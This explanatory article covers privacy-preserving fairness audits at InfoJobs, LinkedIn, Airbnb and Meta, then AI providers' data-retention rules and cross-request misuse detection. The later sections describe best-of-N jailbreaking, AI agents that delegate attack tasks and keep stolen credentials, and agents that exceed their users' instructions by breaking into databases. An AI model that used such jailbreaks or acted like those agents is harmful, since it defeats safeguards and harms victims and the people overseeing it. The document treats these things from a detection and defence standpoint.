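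InfoJobs received an average of 211 applications per job offer. If a fifth of those applicants answered, each offer would have about 42 answers, with about two from a group that made up 5% of respondents. No cryptographic method can produce a useful comparison from two people. Across the whole site, the same response rate would give almost 7,000 answers from that group.

Combining job offers or companies solves the problem of small numbers but can hide discrimination. Suppose that 900 people from a minority apply to one large company that treats them fairly, and 25 apply to each of four small companies where their interview rate is 20 percentage points lower than other applicants'. The average gap is two points if companies are weighted by their number of minority applicants, and 16 points if they are counted equally. FINDHR's researchers recommend reporting both figures, but 25 applicants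 are too few to show with any confidence which of the small companies has a problem.

The groups get even smaller when an auditor looks at combinations of characteristics. Keita explains that discrimination can affect, for example, older women from an ethnic minority in ways that separate checks on age, gender and ethnicity would miss. The protocol can count people with such a combination as easily as any other group, but there may be very few of them.

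### When the people who answer are different

More answers reduce the margin of error, but they do not correct the bias that arises when the people who answer differ from those who decline. A group's low response rate is not always a serious problem. If a group makes up 20% of applicants and its members answer half as often as everyone else, it will seem to make up only 11%. But its measured interview rate will still be about right if those who answer are typical of the group.

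The interview rate is inaccurate when applicants' decision to answer is correlated with the outcome. FINDHR's protocol asks applicants after they know the outcome, and its researchers say nobody yet knows how this timing affects applicants' willingness to answer. Those who were rejected might ignore the request, or they might be the most eager to report what happened.

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for jobs. The employer interviews 300 from A and 200 from B. Half of A's applicants answer the third party's question, whether or not they got an interview. In B, half of those who got an interview answer, but only a quarter of those who were turned down do. The third party therefore hears from 300 members of B, 100 of whom got an interview.

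| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True interview rate | 30% | 20% |
| Rate among those who answered | 30% | 33% |
| Rate after adjusting for outcome | 24% | 27% |
| Possible range, with no assumptions about who declined | 10% to 53% | 8% to 64% |

Group B really has the lower interview rate, but the answers make its rate look higher. With 300 answers, the margin of error for B is about five points, so the result looks fairly precise even though it is wrong. Ten times as many applicants would make the auditor more confident in the wrong result.

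The obvious correction, giving more weight to people whose outcomes make them less likely to answer, still produces the wrong rates. Across both groups, half of the applicants the employer interviewed answered, so each of their answers counts as two people. Of the applicants it rejected, 550 of 1,500 answered, so each of those answers counts as about 2.7. These weights would give the right rates if both groups had responded in the same way, but only B's rejected applicants were unusually reluctant, so B still appears to do better than A. The auditor can't detect this difference from these data because nobody knows the group of an applicant who declined to answer.

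Auditors can avoid making assumptions by calculating a range. The rate for B is lowest if all 950 rejected applicants who declined belong to B and none of the interviewed ones do, and highest if the reverse is true. As with estimates of race from mortgage data, such a range is valid but often too wide to support a conclusion.

Paying people to answer might reduce the bias if it persuaded those who would otherwise decline, but it could also create a new one. Men and people under 45 rated the $5 gift card higher than other participants did. Payment may also conflict with the requirement that consent be freely given, because an unemployed applicant may find even a small sum hard to refuse.

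### Who would be the third party?

Secure multi-party computation is already used outside simulations. As an example, He and colleagues cite the Boston Women's Workforce Council, which uses it to measure pay gaps by gender and race without anyone revealing private information. But for hiring in Europe, nobody has settled who should hold the second share. FINDHR's researchers suggest research centres, non-profits or specialised companies, and want EU guidelines on who qualifies, how to choose them and how often monitoring should take place.

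The survey favours research centres, but a centre that depends on short-term research grants may be poorly suited to running a permanent service. Kilbertus and colleagues gave the role to a regulator, such as a data protection authority or an anti-discrimination agency. Most European countries already have an equality body that helps victims of discrimination, and this body seems a natural candidate. But it would need technical staff, and it might face a conflict of interest if it had promised to use applicants' answers only for monitoring and later wanted to use them in a case against the employer.

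It is also unclear who would pay. FINDHR's protocol makes the developer of the hiring system responsible for setting up the monitoring, but the trial does not estimate the cost of running an independent third party. To get 4,000 answers from a group that makes up 5% of respondents, a scheme would need 80,000 answers in total, because it could not know in advance whom to ask. If applicants were paid $5 per answer, those payments alone would cost $400,000. If employers paid the third party directly, the third party would have a reason to keep them happy.

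That matters because the scheme protects applicants' privacy only if the two parties keep their shares separate. If they combined them, 20 and −17 would add up to 3 again, and every other applicant's value could be recovered the same way. A hacker who broke into both systems could do this too. FINDHR's researchers assume that both parties follow the protocol, even if they are curious about the data, and that they do not collude. Kilbertus and colleagues make the same assumptions and note that a serious risk of collusion would call for more sophisticated cryptography.

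Splitting each answer among more organisations would lower the risk. The code 3 could become 20, −50 and 33, held by the company, a university and an equality body. Any two of them could combine their shares and still learn nothing about the answer. But the calculations would be slower, and the scheme, which does not yet have one independent body, would have to find and pay for two.

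## LinkedIn's encrypted measurement of racial disparities

LinkedIn tests its AI systems for racial disparities without sending data to an outside body. Two teams inside the company each hold part of the data and combine it under encryption, so neither sees all of it. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which the company already uses on live systems. By measuring race, LinkedIn has gone further than the InfoJobs trial, which covered only age and gender. But the two results LinkedIn has published are weak evidence that its systems treat racial groups equally.

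### Why LinkedIn estimates race

About 6% of LinkedIn's US members have stated their race or ethnicity in a voluntary survey. Among those who answered, about 35% of white members and 33% of Black members held senior jobs, compared with the company's estimates of 23% and 22% for its white and Black US members overall. An audit based on the survey alone would therefore give too much weight to people in senior jobs.

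LinkedIn tried to correct for this statistically. The corrected results showed which group did worse but did not reliably show by how much, and every AI system would have needed its own correction. The company therefore adds BISG estimates, based on surnames and postal areas, to the survey answers. Each member gets a probability for each of six categories: white, Black, Hispanic, Asian or Pacific Islander, American Indian or Alaska Native, and multiple races.

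The team compared several versions of BISG with the survey answers. Adding first names, as Elzayn and colleagues did for tax returns, made little difference. Leaving out location slightly improved the overall fit but made the estimates worse for smaller groups, so LinkedIn kept location in the model.

LinkedIn calculates the probabilities again for each test and deletes them afterwards. It considered storing a table of survey answers, some deliberately falsified, but decided against keeping any lasting link between members and racial labels, partly because the labels could be wrong.

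### How two teams combine their data

The responsible AI team, here called the testers, prepares the data on race. It first changes a few survey answers at random and combines the survey data with the BISG estimates. It then lowers every probability above 82.5% by a small random amount, because a survey answer would otherwise appear as 100% and stand out from the estimates.

The product team, which runs the AI system under test, has a separate table showing how the system treated each member. The teams have to match their records without revealing to each other whose records they are. Each team encrypts its own member numbers with a secret key, and the other team then encrypts them again. This works because the method gives the same result in either order. In a toy version, each team raises the member number to a secret power. If the number is 5 and the secret powers are 3 and 2, then:

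(5³)² = (5²)³ = 15,625

The real calculation uses numbers so large that nobody can feasibly work backwards.

The testers first send the product team their table, with the race probabilities encrypted under a key that only the testers have, and delete their readable copy. The product team adds its own layer of encryption to the member numbers and shuffles the rows so that the testers cannot recognise a member from a row's position. It then returns the table, along with its own encrypted table of members' results. The testers match the two tables on the doubly encrypted member numbers and then delete those numbers. Each remaining row contains one unnamed member's race probabilities, which the testers can decrypt, and the same member's results, which they can't.

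The testers now have to do arithmetic on results they cannot read, which is possible with homomorphic encryption. LinkedIn uses the Paillier system, which lets them add two encrypted numbers or multiply an encrypted number by an ordinary one. In a simplified version, suppose 2³ stands for 3 and 2⁴ stands for 4. Multiplying them gives 2⁷, which stands for their sum, 7. Raising 2³ to the fifth power gives 2¹⁵, which stands for 5 × 3. Anyone could decode the numbers in this example, but the Paillier system mixes a fresh random number into each encryption, and only the product team has the key.

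The two operations are enough to compute a weighted total for each racial group. The testers multiply each member's encrypted result by that member's probability of belonging to the group, then add up the products.

### Why a rate needs two totals

A weighted total is not yet a rate. Suppose the auditors want to know how often a system wrongly rejects qualified members of group B:

rate for B = sum of (probability of B × wrongly rejected) ÷ sum of (probability of B × qualified)

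The testers know the probabilities in the table below, and the product team knows the other two columns, where 1 means yes and 0 means no.

| Member | Probability of B | Qualified | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

The top of the fraction is 0.8 and the bottom is 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.7, so the rate for B is 47%. But the Paillier system cannot divide one encrypted number by another. The product team also could not divide member by member before encrypting, because the fourth member is unqualified and would produce 0 ÷ 0. The testers therefore calculate the two totals separately and send both to the product team, which decrypts them and does the division.

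The testers disguise both totals by multiplying them by the same random number before sending them. The system works only with whole numbers, so it scales 0.8 and 1.7 up to 8 and 17. If the random number is 7, the product team decrypts 56 and 119, and 56 ÷ 119 is still 47%. However, reducing 56/119 to its lowest terms gives 8/17, which reveals the original totals, and this would often work with larger numbers too. The harm is limited, because the totals describe whole groups and LinkedIn sets a minimum group size.

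Some measurements require sorting people or checking whether a score passes a threshold, and the Paillier system can't do that either. The product team does these steps before encrypting its results, while it can still read them.

### What the encryption protects

The encryption prevents either team from assembling a list of names, races and outcomes. The teams also destroy their keys after each test, so a hacker who later stole the files could not decrypt them.

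But both teams work for LinkedIn, so members still have to trust the company. In FINDHR's design for job applicants, an employer could identify people's ethnicity only if an outside body broke its promise. LinkedIn's managers could order a list of members' estimated ethnicities, because they have members' surnames and locations and BISG is a public formula. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) similarly question what Meta achieves by protecting its BISG estimates when anyone who knows a person's surname and zip code can make the same estimate.

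The survey answers are different, because nobody can recalculate them from public data. LinkedIn gives them extra protection by adding noise.

### How noise protects a survey answer

The method, called randomised response, dates from 1965. For each survey answer, a computer either keeps the true category or replaces it with one of the other five at random. With six categories, the chances are:

chance of keeping the true answer = e^ε ÷ (e^ε + 5)

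chance of changing it = 5 ÷ (e^ε + 5)

Here e is about 2.718, and a lower ε (epsilon) means more noise and more privacy. LinkedIn sets ε to 4.5.

| | ε = 4.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers changed | 5.3% | 64.8% |
| Chance of a change to any one particular wrong category | 1.1% | 13.0% |
| Ratio of the chance of keeping the answer to that chance | 90 | 2.7 |

The last row makes this a form of differential privacy, which limits how much anyone can learn about a person from a result. At ε = 1, a record marked "Hispanic" is only 2.7 times as likely to come from someone who answered "Hispanic" as from someone who gave any other particular answer. At LinkedIn's setting of 4.5, it is 90 times as likely, so the record is strong evidence of the person's answer. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that 4.5 is high for a strong guarantee on its own, and rely on the encryption, deletion and legal controls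 for most of the protection.

An earlier paper on the system, *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024), says the noise is meant to provide deniability, so that a colleague who sees the results of several tests cannot work out how someone answered the survey. Repeated tests weaken this protection, because LinkedIn deletes the altered answers each time and presumably draws new noise for the next test. If someone managed to see two altered versions of the same person's answer and they matched, the ratio would rise from 90 to about 8,100. LinkedIn could avoid this by storing a single altered copy, but it has ruled that out.

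### What noise costs small groups

Random changes move people out of every group and into every other group. A large group gains few incorrectly assigned people relative to its size, but in a small group they can outnumber the real members. Suppose 100,000 people answer a survey, of whom 60,000 belong to one group and 1,000 to another.

| | Group of 60,000 | Group of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Records marked as this group, ε = 4.5 | 57,264 | 1,989 |
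| Share of those records that are correct | 99% | 48% |
| Records marked as this group, ε = 1 | 26,314 | 13,179 |
| Share of those records that are correct | 80% | 3% |

Even at LinkedIn's setting, more than half of the people labeled as members of the small group do not belong to it. If a system made errors for 20% of that group and 5% of everyone else, an auditor who treated the labels as correct would measure an error rate of about 12% for the group. The measured gap would be about seven percentage points instead of 15.

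An auditor who knows how much noise the computer added can correct for it on average:

estimated size of a group = (records marked as the group − all records × q) ÷ (p − q)

Here p is the chance of keeping a true answer and q is the chance of changing it to one particular wrong category. For the small group at ε = 4.5, this gives (1,989 − 1,052) ÷ 0.937, or 1,000. But the number of changes varies by chance, and the correction cannot remove that variation. At ε = 4.5, the 95% margin of error for the small group is about 70 people. At ε = 1, it is about 940 people, almost the whole of the small group. The margin for the large group at ε = 1 is about 1,190, but that is only 2% of the group.

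Osoba and colleagues do not mention making this correction. It would probably change their results little, since most of their data come from BISG, but it would matter a great deal for a company that relied on survey answers alone.

Adding noise to a finished count distorts it much less than adding noise to each person's answer. With a standard method at ε = 1, a published total for the small group would usually be within three people of the truth. This is why differential privacy did so little harm in the simulations by Zaccour and colleagues, which added noise to tables of counts. But somebody has to hold everyone's true answers in order to count them. Adding noise to each answer avoids this if people do it on their own devices, but LinkedIn already has the true answers, so it loses more accuracy without getting the full privacy benefit.

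### A check on invented data

Encrypted calculations are hard to check because a mistake can corrupt the result and leave nothing readable to inspect. LinkedIn therefore tested its most complicated measurement, the *listwise outcome test*, on invented data with known answers.

This test compares how relevant people next to each other in a ranking turned out to be. On average, the person ranked higher should have been at least as relevant. If Black members placed just below white members regularly turn out to be the better matches, the system is ranking them too low.

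The team created 40,000 simulated searches with fixed differences between neighbouring ranks, such as 0.12 between the first and second and −0.27 between the third and fourth. The encrypted system recovered every difference to within 0.0003, which is good evidence that the arithmetic works. But the team made race unrelated to the outcomes so that it would know the right answers in advance. The data therefore contained no racial disparity, and the test could not show whether the system would detect one. Simulated data with a known racial disparity and realistic BISG estimates would have tested that.

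### The two live measurements

LinkedIn first used the listwise test on a system that ranks members. It combined Black, Hispanic and Native American members into one group and compared them with everyone else. Neither group was ranked significantly too low at any of the top six positions, and LinkedIn classified the system as having low bias.

The groups were combined because the auditor needs enough examples of each ordering in which a member of one group appears directly above a member of another. Six groups have 30 such orderings, while two groups have only two. But a combined result can hide a problem that affects one group. If the system ranked Native American members too low and treated Black and Hispanic members fairly, the much larger numbers of Black and Hispanic members would conceal the problem. The test also could not detect a disadvantage specific to Asian members, because they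 were in the comparison group with white members.

The second measurement covered a system that recommends items to members. LinkedIn scored how close each list of recommendations came to the best possible order, giving the most weight to the top places, and averaged the scores for each of the six groups. The groups' confidence intervals overlapped, so LinkedIn again recorded low bias.

However, all six averages were less than 80% of the average for the full test dataset. Osoba and colleagues think the most likely cause is that the racial measurement covered only part of that dataset. It left out members outside the United States, because BISG relies on US census data, and residents of some US states, because of local privacy laws.

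That explanation requires a large difference between the people included and those left out. If the people included made up half of the full dataset, the others must have scored at least 50% higher on average. The product team could check this without any data on race, by averaging the scores of members in the included states. Osoba and colleagues report no such check, so the measurement could still be wrong. The low scores also affect the result, because the measurement as originally defined flags any group whose average falls too far below the overall average, and might have flagged all six. LinkedIn relied on the overlap between groups instead, because the two populations were so different.

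If LinkedIn's systems treat Black members in the excluded states unfairly, this method will not detect it because of a law intended to protect residents' privacy. Osoba and colleagues do not name the states or say how many members live there.

### What "no significant disparity" can miss

LinkedIn reports a disparity only if the confidence intervals for different groups do not overlap. To calculate the intervals, the testers draw about 1,000 random samples from the encrypted rows and repeat the measurement on each. The intervals account for sampling uncertainty, but not for errors in the BISG estimates.

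As the lending examples showed, weighting people by uncertain estimates of their race often shrinks the measured gap between groups. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge this problem for members whose race is hard to infer from their names and locations, since these members count almost equally towards every group.

Suppose a system gives poor results to 11.5% of group B and 8.5% of group W. An auditor tests it on 10,000 members. Half have a 0.8 probability of belonging to B, and the other half have a 0.2 probability. These probabilities are exactly right.

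| | Interval for B | Interval for W | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor knows everyone's group | 10.6% to 12.4% | 7.7% to 9.3% | No |
| Auditor uses the probabilities | 9.8% to 11.2% | 8.8% to 10.1% | Yes |

Using the probabilities reduces the measured gap from three points to about one, and the intervals overlap. Under LinkedIn's rule, the same system would fail the first audit and pass the second. With 100,000 members, the intervals would be narrow enough not to overlap, but the auditor would still measure a gap of about one point instead of three.

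The overlap rule is also stricter than an ordinary significance test. Suppose one group's rate is 10% and another's is 13%, each with a margin of two percentage points. The intervals overlap between 11% and 12%, but the margin for the difference is only about 2.8 points, so the three-point gap would be significant under an ordinary test. Some caution is reasonable because six groups give 15 pairs to compare, and some pairs will differ by chance. But a stricter rule also makes it easier to miss real gaps, especially for the smallest groups, which have the widest intervals.

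Osoba and colleagues don't publish each group's score or the number of members measured for the two live systems. Those figures would make LinkedIn's results more informative. A narrow interval around a tiny gap would be fairly reassuring, even after allowing for shrinkage, but a wide interval would show very little.

### The price of encryption

Testing the software took at least ten times as much work as testing a comparable system run by a single team. Many of the faults appeared only when the two teams' programs interacted, for example when one tried to read a file before the other had finished writing it. InfoJobs had much less difficulty, but it simulated the third party and measured less sensitive data.

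A company with less money could adopt parts of LinkedIn's method. For instance, it could use BISG probabilities without homomorphic encryption if it trusted one team to see the results. Using the method in Europe would be harder because BISG needs detailed census tables, and European countries do not share a standard set of ethnic categories.

### Airbnb's published gaps

Airbnb has published more about the disparities it found. Its Project Lighthouse, launched in 2020, uses an outside partner to estimate how others would perceive a guest's race. Fortune (2022) reports that the first results came from a random sample of 750,000 reservation requests, with race judged from first names and profile photos. Perceived race suits this purpose because a host who discriminates reacts to what they think a guest's race is.

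According to Osoba and colleagues, Airbnb relies on *k-anonymity*, which makes each person's record look the same as those of at least k − 1 others, and *p-sensitivity*, which requires each group of matching records to include at least p different values of the sensitive attribute. Airbnb does not use differential privacy.

Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) gives the share of booking attempts that succeeded.

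| | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Guests perceived as Black | 91.4% | 94.8% |
| Guests perceived as white | 94.1% | 96.2% |
| Gap | 2.7 points | 1.4 points |

In 2021, bookings by guests perceived as Black failed 46% more often than those by guests perceived as white, and in 2023 they still failed 37% more often. This is a smaller improvement than Airbnb suggests when it describes the gap as nearly cut in half.

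Success rates rose for every group. Airbnb partly credits its own changes, which let more guests book without a host's approval and made pending requests more prominent so that hosts left fewer unanswered. Without a comparison group, it is hard to tell how much those changes contributed. Still, outsiders can see the size of the gap and argue about it, which they cannot do with LinkedIn's results. The latest available update, from December 2024, covers 2023.

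### Meta's reviewer and the noise

Unlike the other two, Meta's Variance Reduction System operates under a legal settlement and changes an AI system's decisions as well as measuring them. In 2022 the US government accused Meta of discriminating in how it showed housing adverts on Facebook. Meta agreed to bring the mix of sex and estimated race among the people who see each advert closer to the mix among those eligible to see it. It also volunteered to extend the changes to job and credit adverts (Ebadolahi, 2025, *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*).

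The system measures the difference, which the settlement calls *variance*, as:

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |share of eligible views − share of actual views|

If men account for 50% of eligible views but only 40% of actual views, and women account for the rest, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%. When an advert drifts too far from its target, the system raises or lowers the advertiser's bids for particular viewers.

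Meta paid the consulting firm Guidehouse to check the results. Its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) covers January to April 2024. For estimated race, 81.4% of housing adverts with at least 300 views had a variance of 10% or less, just above the required 80.1%. Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's exactly, but it worked from totals Meta supplied. It had no access to individual records, so it had to create artificial data to examine how Meta produced the totals.

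Meta also added noise to the counts. According to Imana and colleagues, it did not tell the reviewer the value of ε or how often it added the noise. They warn that if an outsider's test results differed from Meta's, Meta could attribute the difference to noise. They add that noise tends to cause larger errors for smaller groups, and that Meta has not explained how it handles this.

In this case, though, the noise probably did not help Meta pass. Guidehouse reports evidence from Meta that noise increased the measured variance on average, which would make the company look worse. Guidehouse found that Meta had left some views out of the calculation, partly because some audiences were too small for differential privacy, but concluded that the omissions were too few to change the result.

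In an external test, Imana and colleagues ran pairs of identical adverts, one with the system and one without. The system reduced the variance, but adverts cost more per person reached, so a fixed budget reached fewer people. Guidehouse, which received no data on costs, did not cover this problem in its review.

The U.S. Department of Justice's web page on its case against Meta, updated in January 2025, lists five reviews. The last, also by Guidehouse and revised in December 2024, found that Meta had met its targets from May to August 2024. According to the department, court oversight was due to run until 27 June 2026. That date has passed, and it is unclear whether Meta still applies the system.

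### Encryption does not make the data honest

LinkedIn's testers have to trust the product team's results, as Guidehouse had to trust Meta's totals. Homomorphic encryption makes the results harder to check, because the testers cannot see whether individual results are plausible. If the product team left out a month of bad results, by mistake or on purpose, the encrypted calculation would run normally and produce a misleading rate.

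Other cryptographic methods, such as the scheme by Kilbertus and colleagues, certify a model's fairness while keeping the model secret. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a certificate can be mathematically valid and still mislead. It proves how the model performed on the auditor's test data, but a dishonest company that knows those data in advance may be able to pass with a model that behaves very differently on new people. In one experiment, a model certified as more than 99% accurate was less than 30% accurate on fresh data of the same kind. Six of the nine published schemes the researchers examined were at least partly vulnerable.

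Luck and colleagues recommend test data that are independent of both the model and its training data, with a fresh sample for each audit. They prove that a certificate based on such data also holds for new cases of the same kind, within a small margin of error. LinkedIn measures real decisions, so a model that performs well only in tests is less of a concern. But someone outside the product team would have to choose which decisions to measure and take the records directly from the live system.

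## Anthropic's 30-day retention rule and its replacement

Lenders, the IRS and job sites had trouble comparing groups because they did not know who belonged to which group. An AI company looking for fraud or hacking instead needs records of what its customers asked and what its model answered. Some customers require by contract that the company keep neither.

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering that term on its most capable Claude models, because some attacks show up only across many requests. Banks, hospitals and law firms objected. In November Anthropic opened a public test of a replacement in which customers store the records themselves and investigate any alerts. This gives customers back most of the control they wanted, but Anthropic may never find out if a customer is itself doing the harm.

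### What a provider can check without keeping anything

Under a zero data retention (ZDR) contract term, a provider keeps nothing after it answers. ZDR appeals most to regulated businesses, which must follow strict rules on who may see material such as privileged legal advice, unpublished financial information and drug-safety reports. It also leaves the provider with no records to give a court. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that in 2025 a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs for a copyright suit, including some that users had deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect ZDR customers because it had never kept their data.

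The provider can still examine a request while answering it. Programs called classifiers estimate whether the prompt or the response is dangerous, and can block the answer. This may stop someone who asks outright for malware, but it is much less effective against someone who never asks for anything alarming.

### Why ten requests can reveal what one cannot

Suppose a thief has stolen the password to a manufacturer's Claude account and plans to send the company a fake invoice. The thief asks the model which suppliers the company pays the most, who approves the payments, and when that person is on holiday, then asks it to write a note in a supplier's usual style about a change of bank. Employees make requests like these every day, but when they all come from one account in one week, they look a lot like preparation for fraud.

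Suppose also that thieves control one account in 10,000, and that each of these requests is three times as likely to come from a thief as from an employee. Then:

odds that a thief controls the account after n such requests = 3ⁿ ÷ 9,999

| Requests seen together | Probability of a thief |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% |
| 5 | 2.4% |
| 10 | 86% |

A provider that deletes each request before the next one arrives never gets beyond 0.03%, however many the thief sends. The formula treats every request as independent evidence, so ten near-copies of one request would count for less than it calculates.

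But near-copies can themselves be a warning sign. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of *best-of-N jailbreaking*, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. If each variation has a 1% chance of working, sending 300 gives the attacker a 95% chance of at least one success.

A provider could perhaps keep only a running score for each account instead of the text. In the invoice example the score would be a single number, and a count of blocked requests would expose many best-of-N attacks. But a score reflects only the warning signs its designers anticipated, and investigators who later learn of a new method cannot recalculate it. If the scoring software fails, they have nothing to examine. Something close to this happened on Anthropic's own platforms.

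### What the published evidence supports

From May 2025 to April 2026, contractors who gave feedback on Claude's answers used the model without the classifiers that block requests about biological weapons. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary of the company's own report by the security blog ai.rud.is, puts the total at roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic still had transcripts, so it ran a newer classifier over them. The classifier flagged 62 transcripts that weren't deliberate safety tests, and Anthropic found no evidence of worrying misuse. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company nevertheless raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from very low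 to low.

This is a good argument for keeping transcripts longer than 30 days. Under a 30-day limit, Anthropic would have deleted about ten of the eleven months of transcripts before it could check them.

There is less evidence about paying customers. According to ai.rud.is's account of the risk report, attackers have used stolen accounts or keys against the customers who owned them, and Anthropic caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests. Anthropic does not appear to have published how many attacks it found in the retained logs that its classifiers had missed, or how often the logs led to a false alarm. It banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, but that total does not show how many bans depended on seeing more than one request.

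*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites an operation against about 50 organisations in which an AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. The example comes from Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), whose cases all involve the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The retention rule does not cover those models, and eligible customers can still use them with zero data retention. The operation is good evidence that attackers spread their work over many sessions, and a more capable model would presumably help them do more damage, but it does not show that the rule has stopped anyone.

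It is also unclear why the period should be 30 days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic argues for keeping data for "a meaningful period of time" but never for 30 days specifically. If the invoice thief sent one request every five days, a 30-day log would hold only six requests at once, and the probability would reach just 7%.

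Outsiders have had little chance to check any of this. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust with authority to request an external review of the report had not requested one.

### What the rule requires

The rule covers models whose abilities Anthropic thinks would make misuse especially dangerous. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists three generations of Claude Mythos, which only approved partners can use, and Claude Fable, which is generally available. Each Fable model uses the same underlying model as its Mythos counterpart, with extra safeguards, particularly against hacking and biological misuse. The newest, Fable 5.2, has been on the list since 9 November 2026.

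By default, prompts and responses are stored for at least 30 days, and then the system deletes them. This applies on every platform that offers the models, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's Agent Platform, the cloud company holds the data. Consumer plans did not change, because Anthropic already stored those conversations.

Automated systems scan the logs, and by default no Anthropic employee can read them. If a system flags something, a small group of approved reviewers may look at it, and a separate log that they cannot alter records every access. Anthropic also promised not to use the data to train new models or for anything unrelated to safety.

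The system does not delete conversations that are part of a safety investigation or that the law requires Anthropic to keep. Under its general policy, Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. A commenter in the forum thread *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos* complained that this let Anthropic keep data for as long as it liked, and that for programmers who use AI agents, "all traffic" could mean their entire codebase.

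### Why customers objected

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that the businesses the company consulted generally understood the security argument, but many, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models that came with the retention rule. A bank that lets another company hold its data has to tell its own customers, update contracts and meet internal rules on storage and auditing. Many firms also wanted their own staff to do any human review, because those staff already had the training and clearance to see the material.

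Some accounts overstate the legal barrier to adopting the models. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt them because storing proprietary data violates privacy frameworks and the GDPR. But the GDPR's storage limitation principle sets no fixed period, and a provider that keeps logs for 30 days to detect attacks has a reasonable case that it needs them. US health privacy law does not always require zero data retention either. Anthropic's *Claude enterprise solutions* states that healthcare customers can sign the business associate agreement required by that law without it. For many customers, the obstacle was probably a promise to their own clients, or the work of changing that promise.

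The rule also hindered outside testing. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on questions it keeps secret, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept a copy of the questions.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes Anthropic's August risk report, which warned that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt the business, especially if competitors did not follow. That same month, OpenAI instead reaffirmed ZDR and previewed its own system for detecting misuse across requests.

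### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September 2026, after working on it with more than 100 customers. They included some of the largest US banks, so the design reflects what big regulated companies wanted. It works as follows:

1. The model answers a request, and the usual classifiers check it.
2. The prompt and response go into storage that the customer rents from a cloud company, encrypted with the customer's own key. Anthropic and its cloud partners keep no copy after the transfer.
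3. Automated software reads a rolling window of these records, looking for attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons and for signs of stolen passwords or keys. It can also pick up an AI agent that goes beyond its user's instructions, for example by breaking into a database.
4. If the software finds a worrying pattern, it creates an alert called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses.
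5. The customer's security team collects the alert and decides what to do.

Customers can choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but customers pay their cloud provider for the storage.

A copy of every conversation still exists. When the plan leaked, Popular AI (2026) argued in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* that moving a compulsory copy is different from abolishing it. A hacker could steal the customer's copy, and a court might order the customer to produce it. Anthropic's software also has to decrypt the conversations to scan them, even if no employee can see them. When Anthropic announced EFS, it had not explained how that worked or published an independent audit.

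Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that by 23 November 2026 EFS let business customers keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Pogorelec describes the launch as a public beta for eligible organisations, with support for Microsoft's platform still to come. Business customers can therefore use Fable 5.2 in three ways.

| | Who stores the conversations | Who reviews a flagged pattern |
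|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | Anthropic or the cloud company, for at least 30 days | Approved reviewers |
| Temporary ZDR | Nobody | Nobody, since no log exists |
| EFS with all options | The customer | The customer's own staff |

The temporary arrangement lets eligible customers use Fable with ZDR for internal business applications until they move to EFS. Classifiers still check each request, and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement if somebody abuses it. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, which covers Fable 5 and 5.1, gives an end date of 31 December 2026.

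Since September, Anthropic has gone without cross-request detection for some customers on the same models for which it called such detection essential. It may consider the internal tools of known companies fairly safe, but a thief with an employee's stolen password would be using those tools too.

### When the customer is the wrongdoer

Customers can investigate many alerts better than Anthropic can. If an employee asks Claude to probe the company's network for weaknesses, the security team can find out whether that is the employee's job, and it can cancel a stolen password within minutes.

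This fails if the company's leaders or its security team are behind the misuse. An alert would then go to the suspects, who could ignore it and learn from it which behaviour to avoid. They might also be able to tamper with the logs, since the customer controls the storage and the keys. Anthropic has not said publicly what prevents this.

Anthropic still has some protection, because it decides who is eligible and its classifiers can block individual requests. It is unclear whether it receives a count of alerts, or what it would do if a customer ignored a serious alert. Anthropic's announcement of EFS quotes the head of a banking security group, who says that eight of the group's members helped define "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look". This suggests that exceptions may exist, but Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud company's can review the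 conversations.

### Patterns that cross from one customer to another

Suppose the invoice thief has a stolen password for one account at each of five companies and sends two requests through each account. Software that checks each company separately would estimate the probability of a thief at 0.09%. If something links the accounts, such as a shared internet address, software that could treat all ten requests as the work of one user would estimate it at 86%.

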